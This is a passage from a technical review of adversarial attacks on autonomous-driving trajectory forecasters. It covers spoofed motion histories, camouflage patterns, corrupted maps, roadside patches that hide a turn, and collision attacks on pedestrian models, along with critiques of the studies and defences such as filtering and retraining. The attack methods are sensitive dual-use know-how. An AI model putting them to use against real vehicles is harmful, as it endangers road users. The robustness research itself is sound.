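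For each of five successive forecasts, Yu's group search separately for the false current position that would bring the forecast closest to the ego vehicle's path. They join the five positions into one sequence and use particle swarm optimisation to find a set of objects that comes close to producing it. The score rewards matching positions, headings and overall shape of movement.

Zhang's multi-frame attack optimises all the forecasts together, whereas this one optimises each separately so that the gradients do not interfere. The drawback is that each search is run without the false positions found by the others, although the history will include them when the forecaster runs.

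Yu's group compared the two attacks on 50 nuScenes scenes, using the same driving software as Lou's group. The table shows how often the forecast crossed the ego vehicle's planned path at four successive steps, ending at the attack point.

| Attack | Three steps before | Two steps before | One step before | At the attack point | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single position (Lou) | 26% | 10% | 24% | 42% | 26% |
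| Five positions (Yu) | 38% | 58% | 52% | 64% | 53% |

The average over the four steps is the best evidence for the multi-frame attack, because the attack is meant to last. Its lead at the attack point alone is less certain because the results vary a lot between settings. With 5, 10, 15 and 20 particles in the search, the collision rate was 50%, 64%, 44% and 68%. A larger swarm should do no worse, so differences of 20 points can probably arise by chance in 50 scenes.

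Yu and colleagues also say that their attack reduces the average distance between the forecast and the planned path by 47% compared with Lou's. The distance was 8.9 m without an attack, 7.2 m with Lou's and 6.4 m with Yu's. The 47% compares the two reductions, 2.5 m for Yu's attack and 1.7 m for Lou's. The distance itself was 11% smaller with Yu's attack than with Lou's.

The multi-frame attack tolerated errors in the ego vehicle's position much better than the single-position attack. When the vehicle was up to 1 m from the attack point, the distance between the forecast and the planned path stayed below 7.5 m. Under the single-position attack, a 10 cm offset raised this distance from 7.2 m to 10.3 m, which is more than with no attack.

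This is hard to reconcile with Lou's road tests, in which half the runs succeeded after a shift of 1 m. But the two groups measured success differently, and a forecast that moves away from the planned path can still change the plan. Yu's group may also have reproduced Lou's attack imperfectly.

Two of the group's claims lack direct support. They argue that filters would struggle to detect the attack because the forecasts look smooth, but a filter in the tracker works on the history, which may not be smooth. And when they tested both attacks on AgentFormer without redesigning them, the new attack's collision rate was no better than the other's (26% against 28%). All these results come from recorded scenes with simulated objects, so it is unknown whether real objects could produce the five false positions as reliably.

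### Camouflage seen from a changing angle

An attacker can also create a false history through the victim's camera. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a fixed pattern for a car's bodywork that looks different to a passing camera as the viewing angle changes. The detector's box moves a little further in each frame, so the tracker records a car drifting into the ego vehicle's path.

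Ju's group rendered the pattern onto cars in nuScenes images and tested three camera-based detectors. In their main tests, the detected box was off by 0.12 m on average in the first frame, 0.29 m in the second and 0.52 m in the third. The forecast moved by about 3 m, and the planner braked hard in 55% to 62% of cases, depending on the driving software.

One of the two software set-ups used AB3DMOT, a tracker that smooths positions with a Kalman filter, which weighs each new measurement against the predicted motion. The attack still caused hard braking in 55% of cases with this set-up, consistent with the idea that a steady drift can remain after smoothing.

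The highest reported success rate, 87.5%, comes from only eight scenes, and Ju's group designed the pattern on the same eight. The group did not paint a real car, and it notes that recorded data and simulation may not reflect real driving conditions. The attack also depends on knowing the victim's detector. When the group tested a pattern on a different detector, the box was off by at most 0.13 m in the third frame, which is small enough to be mistaken for ordinary detection noise.

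## Altering the road map instead of the motion

A forecaster that uses a map can go wrong even when every track is correct. Some researchers test this by giving the forecaster a false map of the real road and measuring how far its forecasts move. Others bend the road itself, supply a correct map of the new road, and check whether the forecasts follow the bend. A good result on one test is weak evidence of a good result on the other, because a forecaster that ignored the map would be unaffected by false maps but would predict straight motion at every unexpected bend.

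### How the road reaches the forecaster

Trajectron++ and AgentFormer receive the map as an image drawn from above, with a separate black-and-white layer for each kind of feature, such as drivable area, stop lines and pedestrian crossings. For each agent, the software cuts out the surrounding square of the map and rotates it to match the agent's heading. An image network condenses the square into a short list of numbers, which the forecaster combines with the agent's motion.

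Other forecasters receive the map as lines. LaPred represents each lane as a row of evenly spaced points. PGP cuts the lane centrelines into short segments and links them in a graph. Each node records a segment's coordinates and direction, and whether it lies on a stop line or a crossing.

An attacker or tester can change pixels in an image map, or move points in a map made of lines. Zheng, Ying and colleagues (2023) did both in *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*.

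### Who could change a map

Zheng and colleagues assume an attacker who can write to the server from which vehicles download their maps. The attacker never has to drive near the victim but must first break into a well-guarded system. With that access, the attacker could also delete whole lanes, so the only reason to make small changes is to escape notice.

Shared maps are easier to attack. Some companies combine maps from many customers' cars into one, and Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* that a single corrupted upload could mislead every vehicle that relies on the result. Their own attack targets cars that build the map from their cameras as they drive, so it needs no server access.

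Maps also go wrong without an attacker. Liu, Xing and Wang (2024), in *Map-Free Trajectory Prediction with Map Distillation and Hierarchical Encoding*, list road works and errors in the vehicle's estimate of its own position as causes. If that estimate is 1 m off, the whole map shifts by 1 m relative to the tracks.

### How much a false map changes the forecast

Zheng and colleagues used PGD to raise the sum of ADE and FDE, scoring the best of ten forecasts. They tried three kinds of change:

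- Fractional pixel changes. Each pixel has a value between 0 and 1, which may change by up to 0.03.
- Flipped pixels. Up to 50 pixels in a map of 100 by 100 may switch from 0 to 1 or back. Each round flips the five with the largest gradients.
- Moved points. Each coordinate may change by up to 1 m, so a point can move up to 1.4 m diagonally.

The black-box attacks used particle swarm optimisation. On image maps, it searched for the position, size and rotation of two rectangular patches of flipped pixels. On maps made of lines, it moved the lines' points directly. The table gives the ADE in metres on the nuScenes validation set.

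| Forecaster | Map | Clean | White-box, fractional pixels or moved points | White-box, flipped pixels | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | image | 2.37 | 4.43 | 3.45 | 2.71 |
| AgentFormer | image | 1.45 | 2.59 | 2.31 | 1.70 |
| PGP | lines | 0.94 | 1.61 | – | 1.26 |
| LaPred | lines | 1.22 | 1.73 | – | 1.41 |

The strongest attacks raised FDE even more, by 75% to 131%. These results are more serious because the error is measured on the best of ten forecasts, so it rises only if even the best forecast gets worse. In one scene, the altered map made Trajectron++ forecast a turn in the wrong direction for a car that turned left.

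An attacker who edits the map file may not be able to cause the largest errors seen on image maps. Zheng's group expects such files to store only zeros and ones, so a pixel changed from 1 to 0.97 would round back to 1. The file could still store flipped pixels, which raised ADE by 46% for Trajectron++ and 59% for AgentFormer.

Even these figures are upper estimates for an attack through a server, because the search makes a separate false map for each agent at each moment, using the agent's history and its true future. An intruder would have to choose one change before the traffic arrives, and Zheng's group report no test of a single change on many cars.

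The black-box attacks were much weaker, raising ADE by 14% to 34%. The swarm had matched PGD on Apolloscape motion histories, but there it had only 12 numbers to search, far fewer than a map has.

### Filtering out the changes

LaPred resisted the attack better than PGP, and Zheng and colleagues suspected that its first layer was the reason. This layer blends each map point with its neighbours along the lane, which averages out small displacements. When they removed the layer and retrained the model, ADE under attack on ten scenes rose from 1.71 m to 2.49 m, while the clean error rose only from 1.10 m to 1.20 m.

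This suggested defending line-based maps by smoothing each lane before passing it to the forecaster. For image maps, the group used a filter that deletes marks too small to contain a 3-by-3-pixel square and fills gaps of the same size. They tested both defences on the same ten scenes.

| Forecaster | ADE, clean (m) | ADE, attacked (m) | ADE, attacked and filtered (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 1.31 | 2.05 | 1.32 |
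| AgentFormer | 2.21 | 3.72 | 2.23 |
| PGP | 0.80 | 1.35 | 1.12 |
| LaPred | 1.10 | 1.71 | 1.01 |

The image filter removed nearly all of the damage, while smoothing the lanes removed less than half of it for PGP. The LaPred result is doubtful because its filtered ADE is lower than its clean ADE, yet its filtered FDE is 3.28 m, compared with 2.04 m on clean maps.

Ten scenes are also too few to represent the dataset. AgentFormer's clean error is 2.21 m on these scenes but 1.45 m on the full validation set, while Trajectron++'s is much lower on the ten scenes than on the full set.

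Zheng's group do not describe an attacker who knows about the filter and works around it. Such an attacker could flip pixels in 3-by-3 blocks, which the filter leaves in place, and the 50-pixel limit allows five such blocks. Blocks may do less harm than scattered pixels, since the rectangular patches in the black-box tests raised ADE by at most 17%. But a white-box search would probably place the blocks better than the swarm placed the patches.

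### Bending the road

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, kept the map correct and changed the road. They took scenes from Argoverse and moved every map point sideways by an amount that depends on its distance ahead of the car. The first 5 m stay as they were, and the other road users move with the road. For a single turn, a point at distance $s$ beyond those 5 m moves sideways by

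$$f(s) = \alpha_2\, s^{\alpha_3} \quad \text{for } 0 \le s \le \alpha_1$$

After $\alpha_1$ metres, the road continues straight in its new direction. One example uses $\alpha_1 = 10$, $\alpha_2 = 0.002$ and $\alpha_3 = 3$. These values shift a straight road 2 m sideways over 10 m and turn it by 31 degrees. A second shape adds an opposite turn a little later, and a third makes the road weave from side to side.

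A car that enters a sharp bend too fast can't stay on the road, so the method limits its speed to

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu g R}$$

Here $R$ is the radius of the tightest part of the road, $g$ is gravitational acceleration, and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, set to 0.7. The example bend has a minimum radius of about 12.7 m, which gives a limit of 9.3 m/s (34 km/h). If the recorded car was faster, the method slows down its whole history.

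This limit allows a sideways acceleration of 6.9 m/s², but most drivers would take the bend more slowly. Some of the histories therefore show a car that could make the turn but approaches it unusually fast.

For each scene, the search tries 60 rounds of road shapes and keeps the one that puts the most forecast points outside the drivable area. It needs no gradients. Bahari's group ran it on three forecasters trained on Argoverse and on a rule-based model that follows the centre of the lane within a car's steering limits. The table gives the off-road rate.

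| Forecaster | Recorded roads | Single turn | Double turn | Weaving road | Worst shape found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2% | 77% | 76% | 80% | 82% |
| WIMP | 1% | 46% | 50% | 58% | 63% |
| LaneGCN | 1% | 40% | 60% | 62% | 66% |
| Rule-based model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rule-based model stayed on the road every time, which is good evidence that a car could drive these roads. When Bahari's group left out scenes where failure was almost impossible, such as those with a stationary car, LaneGCN's failure rate rose to 81%.

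The search picks the worst road shape for each scene, so these percentages are not failure rates for unfamiliar roads in general. On roads that the search had chosen to make DATF fail, LaneGCN predicted off-road trajectories in 44% of cases. A random sample of real bends would probably give a lower figure.

Bahari and colleagues think the training data causes these failures. In most recordings, the last two seconds of motion are enough to predict where the car is going, so a forecaster can score well without relying much on the road layout. In the altered scenes, the car is still driving straight when the forecaster makes its prediction, and only the map shows the bend. They present this as a hypothesis, but it fits their finding that sharper bends cause more failures.

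### Real streets and retraining

To find out whether such roads exist, Bahari's group took 20,000 random 200 m by 200 m squares from OpenStreetMap, a free public map, for each of four places: New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico. They used LaneGCN's map encoder to find the ten squares most similar to a generated road, and ran the forecaster there. In all four places, its predictions left the road at some locations and stayed on it at others. The group gives no failure rate, so the result shows that roads where the forecaster fails exist, but not how common they are.

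The group then trained LaneGCN for ten more passes over a mix of original and generated scenes. Its off-road rate fell from 66% to 46% on the most sharply bent roads and from 35% to 21% on moderately bent ones, but barely changed on the mildest. Its errors on the original scenes stayed the same, with an ADE of 1.35 m and an FDE of 2.98 m.

The retrained model still fails on almost half of the hardest scenes. The test roads come from the same three formulas as the training roads, so the improvement may not extend to other layouts. Lane merges, which Bahari's group added separately, caused off-road forecasts in 14% of scenes before retraining.

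### Why a map can both protect and expose a forecaster

The earlier results showed that a map helps against false motion. Zhang and colleagues write that a map cut the ADE of Trajectron++ by 22% on clean data and 31% under attack, but their results table gives reductions of 49% and 22%. The text probably quotes the wrong figures, since 22% and 31% match the reductions in ADE and FDE under attack. The table below compares these results with those of Cao and colleagues, using their stronger attack.

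| Study | Forecaster | ADE, clean, without and with map (m) | Reduction | ADE, attacked, without and with map (m) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Trajectron++ | 5.31, 2.69 | 49% | 8.73, 6.81 | 22% |
| Cao and colleagues | Trajectron++ | 2.10, 1.88 | 10% | 3.58, 3.20 | 11% |
| Cao and colleagues | AgentFormer | 2.20, 1.83 | 17% | 3.81, 3.39 | 11% |

The map lowered the error under attack in every case. The reduction was smaller than on clean data in two of the three rows and almost the same in the third, so the map seems to improve forecasts in general more than it protects them from attacks.

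*DTP-Attack*, which searches for the smallest change that causes a fixed error, gives stronger evidence that a map protects the model. Adding a map to Trajectron++ cut the attack success rate from 78% to 41%. The off-road rate under attack also fell from 12.9% to 5.9%, although the attacked forecasts with a map had only half the ADE to begin with.

A simple model explains how the same map can reduce one risk and create another. Suppose the forecaster estimates a car's sideways position from its motion, estimates it again from the map, and takes a weighted average:

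$$\hat{y} = w\,y_{\text{motion}} + (1-w)\,y_{\text{map}}$$

Without a map, $w = 1$. Suppose that a false history shifts the motion estimate by 4 m, a false map shifts the map estimate by 2 m, and an unfamiliar bend makes the motion estimate wrong by 6 m. The forecast errors are then:

| Situation | Without a map ($w = 1$) | With a map ($w = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| False history, correct map | 4 m | 2.4 m |
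| False map, correct history | 0 m | 0.8 m |
| Correct map of an unfamiliar bend | 6 m | 3.6 m |

Real networks don't use a fixed weight, but the trade-off is similar. A forecaster that relies more on the map is less affected by false motion and handles new roads better, but is more affected by a false map. Retraining on bent roads probably makes a forecaster rely more on the map, so it may also make map attacks more effective, though Bahari's group did not test this.

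### Maps built while driving

According to Lou, Xu and colleagues, companies such as Mobileye, XPeng and Li Auto now build maps from the car's own sensors. Even without an attacker, these maps contain errors that can make forecasts less accurate. *Uncertainty Matters* (Gogoi, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on nuScenes with HiVT, a transformer-based forecaster. When a map generated by the MapTR network replaced the true map, the average displacement error of the best of six forecasts rose 20%, from 0.336 m to 0.402 m, and the miss rate rose from 5.4% to 9.8%.

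A more accurate map did not always lead to better forecasts. MapTRv2, the successor to MapTR, scored higher on map accuracy, but HiVT's error was slightly higher with MapTRv2's maps than with MapTR's, at 0.406 m. A version of MapTRv2 that also draws lane centrelines reduced the error to 0.379 m. The features a map contains may matter as much for forecasting as how precisely it places them.

Gogoi and colleagues then had the map network output an uncertainty for each point and how the errors of neighbouring points were related, since a calibration error, for example, shifts a whole lane marking in one direction. This let HiVT learn when to rely less on the map, and its error fell to 0.342 m, only 2% above the result with the true map. *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (2025) found that the benefit depends on how the agent is moving.

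These are ordinary errors, and it is unclear whether the method would help against deliberate ones, because an attack can succeed by making the map network confident in a false road. Lou, Xu and colleagues found that map networks tend to draw both sides of a road alike, a weakness that could allow such an attack. Without any interference, MapTR drew about a third of 100 asymmetric scenes, such as forks, as symmetric, and VectorMapNet did so with 60.

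The group exploited this by placing a flashlight or a printed patch at the roadside to hide the point where one edge of the road turns away. The map network then copied the straight edge on the opposite side, so the turn disappeared from the map. This made the planned route unreachable in up to 44% of the nuScenes scenes they tested. They also reproduced the false maps with a real test car at five locations. *TwinIR* (2026) reports that attacks on a single point can fail because the unaffected edge preserves the shape of the road, and proposes attacking two points at once.

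Lou's group measured the effect on the ego vehicle's planned path, not on forecasts of other cars. If a turn is missing from the map, a forecaster could easily fail to predict that the car ahead will take it, but no published test seems to have measured how often this happens.

Some forecasters make predictions without a map. Liu's group uses maps only during training, so an attacker has no map to falsify once the car is on the road. *BEVTraj* (2025) replaces the map with features computed directly from the car's sensors. This removes the map server as a target, but a light shone into the camera might still distort those features.

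## Testing whether forecasters understand interaction between road users

Besides the map, a forecaster uses the motion of other road users as context. When two people walk towards each other on a narrow pavement, an observer expects at least one of them to step aside, even if both have walked straight so far. A forecaster that has learned how people interact should predict the same.

Researchers have tested this understanding in two main ways. Some slightly change one person's history and check whether the predicted trajectories then collide. Others delete road users who had no influence on the target and check whether the target's predicted trajectory changes.

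### How forecasters represent interaction

Most forecasters share a basic design, which Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) set out in *You Mostly Walk Alone*. One network condenses the history of each agent $i$ into a list of numbers $F^i$. Another does the same for each pair of agents, which gives $E^{ij}$. The forecaster then merges the pair lists for agent $i$ into one, for example by averaging them over $N_i$, the set of agents that count as its neighbours:

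$$\bar{E}^i = \frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j\in N_i} E^{ij}$$

Here $|N_i|$ is the number of neighbours. A decoder turns $F^i$ and $\bar{E}^i$ into the forecast.

The designs differ mainly in how they merge the neighbours:

- Pooling uses a fixed operation. Social-LSTM combines the network's internal states for people within a set radius, and Social-GAN keeps the largest value of each feature.
- Attention uses learned weights. A transformer treats each person as a separate input and learns how much each one matters to the forecast, as *Selective Social-Interaction via Individual Importance for Fast Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) explains.
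- Graph networks treat people as nodes and their interactions as edges. Social-STGCNN weights the edges by a hand-written rule. Trajectron++ gives them a direction, so one agent can influence another without being influenced in return.

None of these designs contains a rule that two people can't be in the same place at the same time. The networks are trained to make forecasts close to the recorded path, so they learn avoidance only to the extent that it brings their forecasts closer to that path.

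### Why a low error does not show that a forecaster has learned avoidance

In most recordings, people rarely have to avoid anyone, so a forecaster can score well by extending each person's current path. ADE is also too coarse to distinguish a near miss from a collision. Suppose two people pass 0.6 m apart and each forecast is off by 0.25 m towards the other. The forecast paths then come within 0.1 m of each other, although 0.25 m is less than half the ADE of D-Pool, the pedestrian forecaster that Saadatnejad's group studied most closely.

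Developers often compare a model that takes neighbours as input with one that doesn't. In *Three-Step Hierarchical Transformer for Multi-Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2026), adding the other pedestrians' tracks cut ADE from 1.35 m to 1.02 m. The neighbours' tracks evidently help prediction, but the reason may have little to do with avoidance. Friends who walk together move at the same speed in the same direction, so one person's track helps predict the other's.

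Makansi and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to measure how much each input contributes to accuracy. The method averages the effect of adding an input over every combination of the other inputs. For example, a forecaster's error might be 5.0 m with no useful input, 1.0 m with the target's own history, 4.8 m with a neighbour's history and 0.9 m with both. The neighbour's history reduces the error by 0.2 m on its own and by 0.1 m when added to the target's history, so its contribution is the average, 0.15 m. The target's own history contributes 3.95 m.

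Makansi's group removed a neighbour by cutting its edge in the graph, and removed the target's history by replacing it with that of a person standing still. They then identified the most helpful neighbour in each scene and averaged these neighbours' contributions over the dataset.

Information about neighbours did not improve the accuracy of Trajectron++ or PECNet, a pedestrian forecaster with attention-based pooling, on ETH/UCY, nuScenes or the Stanford Drone Dataset of campus traffic. The tested models did use interaction on player tracks from sports matches, where it matters far more. The designs can therefore learn interaction, but the usual recordings provide little training signal for it.

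Makansi's group conclude that these models use only the target's own past on the standard datasets. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because their score measures whether neighbours improve the forecast. A neighbour that often changes the forecast, but worsens it as often as it improves it, would score close to zero even though the model uses it.

### Steering two forecasts into a collision

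The attack by Saadatnejad and colleagues directly tests whether forecasters account for people avoiding each other. It changes one pedestrian's past trajectory until the forecasts bring that person within 0.2 m of a neighbour, close enough that real bodies would overlap.

With five neighbours and 12 future steps, the search can shrink any of 60 distances between the altered pedestrian's forecast and a neighbour's. Shrinking all 60 at once on D-Pool produced collisions in only 44.7% of scenes, with an average change of 17.9 cm per position. Shrinking just the smallest distance raised the rate to 84.8% and cut the average change to 4.1 cm.

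The closest neighbour isn't always the easiest to hit, however, so the final version learns where to aim. It gives each distance a weight $w_{j,t}$ and adjusts the weights together with the change $\delta$:

$$\min_{\delta,\,W}\ \sum_{j,t} w_{j,t}\tanh(d_{j,t}) + 0.1\,\lVert\delta\rVert - 0.5\,\lVert W\rVert, \qquad w_{j,t}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j,t} w_{j,t}=1$$

The first term pulls the weighted pairs together. Because tanh levels off at large distances, a pair 1 m apart is pulled about 40 times as hard as an equally weighted pair 3 m apart. The second term keeps the change small. The third rewards uneven weights, since $\lVert W\rVert$ is 1 when a single distance has all the weight and only 0.13 when 60 distances share it equally. The weights start equal and end up almost entirely on one neighbour at one step.

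This version reached 88.0% on D-Pool with an average change of 4.2 cm. Nearly all of the improvement over the first version therefore comes from having one target rather than from learning which one. The table gives the results for all six forecasters.

| Forecaster | How it handles neighbours | Forecast collisions, clean | Forecast collisions, attacked | Average change per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
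| Social-LSTM | pooling | 7.8% | 89.8% | 3.1 cm |
| Social-Attention | attention | 9.4% | 86.4% | 5.7 cm |
| Social-GAN | pooling | 13.9% | 85.0% | 3.4 cm |
| D-Pool | pooling | 7.3% | 88.0% | 4.2 cm |
| Social-STGCNN | graph | 16.3% | 59.1% | 11 cm |
| PECNet | attention-based pooling | 15.0% | 64.9% | 7.1 cm |

Social-STGCNN and PECNet appear to resist the attacks best, but Saadatnejad's group tested each of them on different data from the other four models. The results without an attack deserve as much attention as those with one, because even with unaltered histories, these forecasters sometimes predicted that people would walk through each other.

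### What a forecast collision proves

A forecast collision shows that the forecaster has not learned that people almost always avoid collisions, but the input that caused the error may never occur in a real crowd.

Each altered history is plausible on its own. Shifting one position by 4 cm changes the implied acceleration by 0.5 m/s² at 2.5 Hz, which any walker can manage, and ordinary tracking errors are larger. These histories are unusual because the search used the forecaster's gradients to help choose the shifts. The 88% is therefore the share of scenes in which the search found a small harmful change, and it gives little indication of how often such a change would occur. The 17.6% produced by random noise is a better guide to the effect of poor tracking, although that noise was nearly five times as large.

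A forecaster that ignored other people would also fail this test. If it only extended the latest velocity, moving the last two positions 4 cm in opposite directions would shift its forecast by about 1 m after 4.8 seconds, enough to collide with any other forecast that passes nearby. This may partly explain why the altered histories transferred so well between forecasters. Among the four that shared a dataset, histories built against one caused collisions in 41% to 88% of scenes on another.

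Saadatnejad's group tested whether the networks react to neighbours by running the search with the neighbours' forecasts frozen. The search steered the pedestrian towards where the frozen forecast placed the neighbour. When the real forecaster ran on the result, the neighbour's forecast moved out of the way, avoiding the collision. The forecaster had therefore learned some avoidance, and the full attack succeeds by accounting for it. This evidence comes from a single illustrated scene.

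Not every collision between forecasts should count as a mistake, because many forecasters predict each person separately. If two people meet head-on and each is slightly more likely to step north than south, the most likely forecast for both is north. The two forecasts then collide, even though each can be correct for that person alone. The collision matters if a planner treats the two forecasts as a joint prediction.

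Saadatnejad's group ran a simpler test that avoids most of these problems. They placed two simulated pedestrians on crossing paths with a little random noise, and repeated this 1,000 times for each future step at which the paths could cross. D-Pool and Social-LSTM often forecast a collision. The collision rate did not fall steadily as the crossing moved later, even though later crossings leave more time to react. In an example scene, the social force model, a hand-written model in which people repel each other, slowed a pedestrian down early and avoided the collision. People could easily walk these paths, so this test is better evidence than the attack that the forecasters lack a rule for avoiding collisions.

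The social force model was also robust to histories designed to mislead the networks, with collisions in at most 1.3% of scenes. But Saadatnejad's group did not design an attack against this model, and it predicts real paths less accurately than the networks.

For an automated vehicle, missing a real collision is worse than predicting a false one. In the L-GAP experiments, Schumann and colleagues searched for motion that led to a collision the model did not forecast. At least 70% of the altered histories achieved this, whichever limits they imposed on the motion. With the limits on acceleration and curvature, ADE and FDE were about the same as on clean data or lower, so these standard scores would not have revealed the failure. The forecast came only 1.2 seconds before the possible collision.

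### Retraining on the collisions

Saadatnejad's group then continued training D-Pool on a mix of ordinary data and adversarial histories altered by at most 3 cm. Under an attack with this tighter limit, the share of scenes with a forecast collision fell from 37.3% to 14.7%. Training on random noise instead lowered it only to 36.1%, so the benefit came from the adversarial histories rather than from extra variety.

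On clean data, the rate fell from 7.3% to 6.5%, and ADE rose from 0.57 m to 0.60 m. If the retrained model had properly learned that people avoid each other, its forecasts on clean data should have improved more. It seems mainly to have become less sensitive to small shifts.

### Deleting road users who do not matter

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested forecasters' understanding of interaction without using an attacker. They asked people to watch scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and mark every car, cyclist or pedestrian that influenced the recording vehicle's driver in any way. They then deleted the unmarked road users and compared the forecasts for the recording vehicle before and after.

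This test doesn't require a search for harmful inputs, because the labels alone determine which road users to delete. The correct answer is also known, because if the driver would have taken the same path without a row of parked cars, the recorded path is still valid after they are removed. Attacks that alter the target car's history don't guarantee this, since the altered car may no longer be able to drive the recorded path.

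Five people labelled each scene, and an agent counted as relevant if any of them marked it. They were instructed to mark an agent when in doubt. Even so, only 13% of agents counted as relevant, so the full deletion removes most of the agents in the scene.

The average error barely changed, because deletions made many forecasts better and many others worse. For MultiPath++, a forecaster based on a recurrent network, the error fell in 43% of scenes. Roelofs's group therefore averaged the absolute change in error across scenes. If the error rises by 0.3 m in one scene and falls by 0.3 m in another, the average error stays the same but the average absolute change is 0.3 m. The table uses the ADE of the best of six forecasts, in metres.

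| Forecaster | Trained to forecast | Clean error | Error after deletion | Average change per scene | Change as share of clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | recording vehicle | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 | 37.5% |
| SceneTransformer | recording vehicle | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | recording vehicle | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 | 25.7% |
| MultiPath++ | all agents | 0.900 | 0.945 | 0.226 | 25.1% |
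| SceneTransformer, each agent separately | all agents | 0.305 | 0.328 | 0.081 | 26.6% |
| SceneTransformer, agents jointly | all agents | 0.493 | 0.504 | 0.170 | 34.5% |

In most scenes the error changed by 0.1 m or less, but in a few it changed by more than 1 m, and sometimes by up to 8 m. In one scene, SceneTransformer no longer predicted the right turn that the vehicle actually made. The version that forecasts all agents jointly was more sensitive than the one that treats them separately. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that modelling agents jointly makes the network rely more on irrelevant agents.

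The forecasters distinguish relevant agents from irrelevant ones to some degree. Averaged over all models, deleting the relevant agents changed the error by 0.145 m, and deleting the same number of irrelevant ones changed it by 0.051 m. But deleting all the irrelevant agents changed it by 0.131 m, almost as much as deleting the relevant ones.

Some of that sensitivity may be reasonable. Labellers did not have to trace chains of influence, so in a queue of five cars they needed to mark only the car directly ahead. But a good forecaster could expect the whole queue to slow down if the first car brakes, so deleting that car removes useful information.

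Roelofs's group offers other explanations. Nearly empty scenes may be too rare in the training data, and the networks may infer where the road runs from the cars on it instead of from the map. After some deletions, the forecasts ignored the road layout. This fits the off-road forecasts on Bahari's bent roads, which also suggested that forecasters use the map too little.

Roelofs's group reduced the average change somewhat, from 0.226 m to 0.183 m, by randomly dropping stationary agents while training MultiPath++ on all agents. The clean error also fell, from 0.900 m to 0.819 m, whereas Saadatnejad's retraining reduced accuracy. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) trains on labels from simulation that show which agents influence each other. Its method gave more accurate forecasts with only a quarter of the real data.

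A tester can also add road users. *SocialCircle+* (2024) places an invented pedestrian in a scene and compares the forecasts with and without the pedestrian. Unlike deleting road users, this checks whether a forecaster reacts to a new obstacle, but the comparison is visual and produces no score.

### Two results from attacks on vehicles

A false history should do less damage to a forecaster that understands interaction when other cars are nearby, because a lane change into an occupied lane is implausible. Removing those cars should then make the attack stronger. But when Zhang and colleagues thinned out the traffic on Apolloscape, the error under attack hardly changed. The lane beside the target was probably already empty in many scenes, so a restraining effect in the few crowded ones could have disappeared in the average.

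Cao and colleagues measured how an attacker's false motion history affects the forecasts for other cars. Because the attack changes only the attacker's motion, it can affect those forecasts only through the part of the network that handles interaction.

| Forecaster | Whose forecast | ADE (m) | FDE (m) | Miss rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | attacker | 8.12 | 12.35 | 57.3% | 18.6% |
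| AgentFormer | other agents | 2.03 | 4.21 | 30.3% | 5.1% |
| Trajectron++ | attacker | 8.75 | 13.27 | 59.6% | 16.6% |
| Trajectron++ | other agents | 1.98 | 4.68 | 43.0% | 8.7% |

The attacker's own forecast was far easier to corrupt than its neighbours' forecasts. The clean ADE with a map was 1.83 m for AgentFormer and 1.88 m for Trajectron++, and the neighbours' forecasts under attack were only 0.1 to 0.2 m worse. Cao's group do not state whether the attacked runs used the map. If they did not, the attack would have had no measurable effect on the neighbours, because the clean errors without a map are higher than the attacked errors in the table.

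However, averages can hide individual bad cases. In one of Cao's examples, the attack changed the forecast for another car from a right turn to a left turn without altering that car's history.

Cao and colleagues also write that the attack produced a larger error in the attacker's forecast for AgentFormer than for Trajectron++, and suggest that AgentFormer is more vulnerable because it directly links all agents and times. In their results, however, the ADE, FDE and miss rate show the opposite, and only the off-road rate supports their claim.

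The small effect on neighbours does not necessarily show that the forecaster is robust, because a forecaster that ignores other road users can't be misled through them. Makansi's result for the same model and dataset, Trajectron++ on nuScenes, points to that explanation. If it is correct, a forecaster that learned more about interaction could become easier to attack through a neighbour, unless it also learned which neighbours matter.

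### Newer pedestrian forecasters

Recent pedestrian forecasters are designed to model interaction more explicitly. *Learn to Quantify Social Interaction with Constraints for Pedestrian Walking* (2026) criticises earlier models for pooling all kinds of interaction together, and distinguishes aggressive, mild and absent interaction. *Trustworthy Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction via Pattern-Aware Interaction Modeling* (2025) builds interaction patterns into a transformer and claims greater robustness in crowded scenes. It supports this claim mainly with a case study and accuracy results in dense and sparse scenes, which do not show how the model's predictions would change if the observed history were altered.

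The weights a network gives to neighbours are not reliable evidence that it understands interaction either. *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Based on Social Interactions Learning With Random Weights* (2025) describes a case in which the target's forecast gave less weight to a neighbour the target might collide with than to another neighbour.

Some developers now build forecasters on language models, and *Revisiting Numerical Forecasting Models for Language-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2026) continues this work. The closest published test, *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* (2025), covers vehicles. It used a black-box search to change a single feature of a surrounding vehicle, which made fine-tuned language models predict paths and lane changes less accurately. These models evidently use information about surrounding vehicles, and an attacker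 can exploit that. The study did not compare them with other kinds of forecaster, so it is unclear whether they are more vulnerable.

Recent robustness tests on pedestrian forecasters are hard to find, apart from work on guarantees such as *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026). No one seems to have published results of the collision attack or the deletion test on a pedestrian forecaster based on a language model.

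## From a wrong forecast to braking or collision

A forecast error matters only if it changes the ego vehicle's plan, so a larger error is not necessarily more harmful. When a car is 40 m behind the ego vehicle, forecasting its position 5 m too far back does not change the planned path. But if the forecaster places a car in the next lane 2 m too close, the planner may expect a collision and brake.

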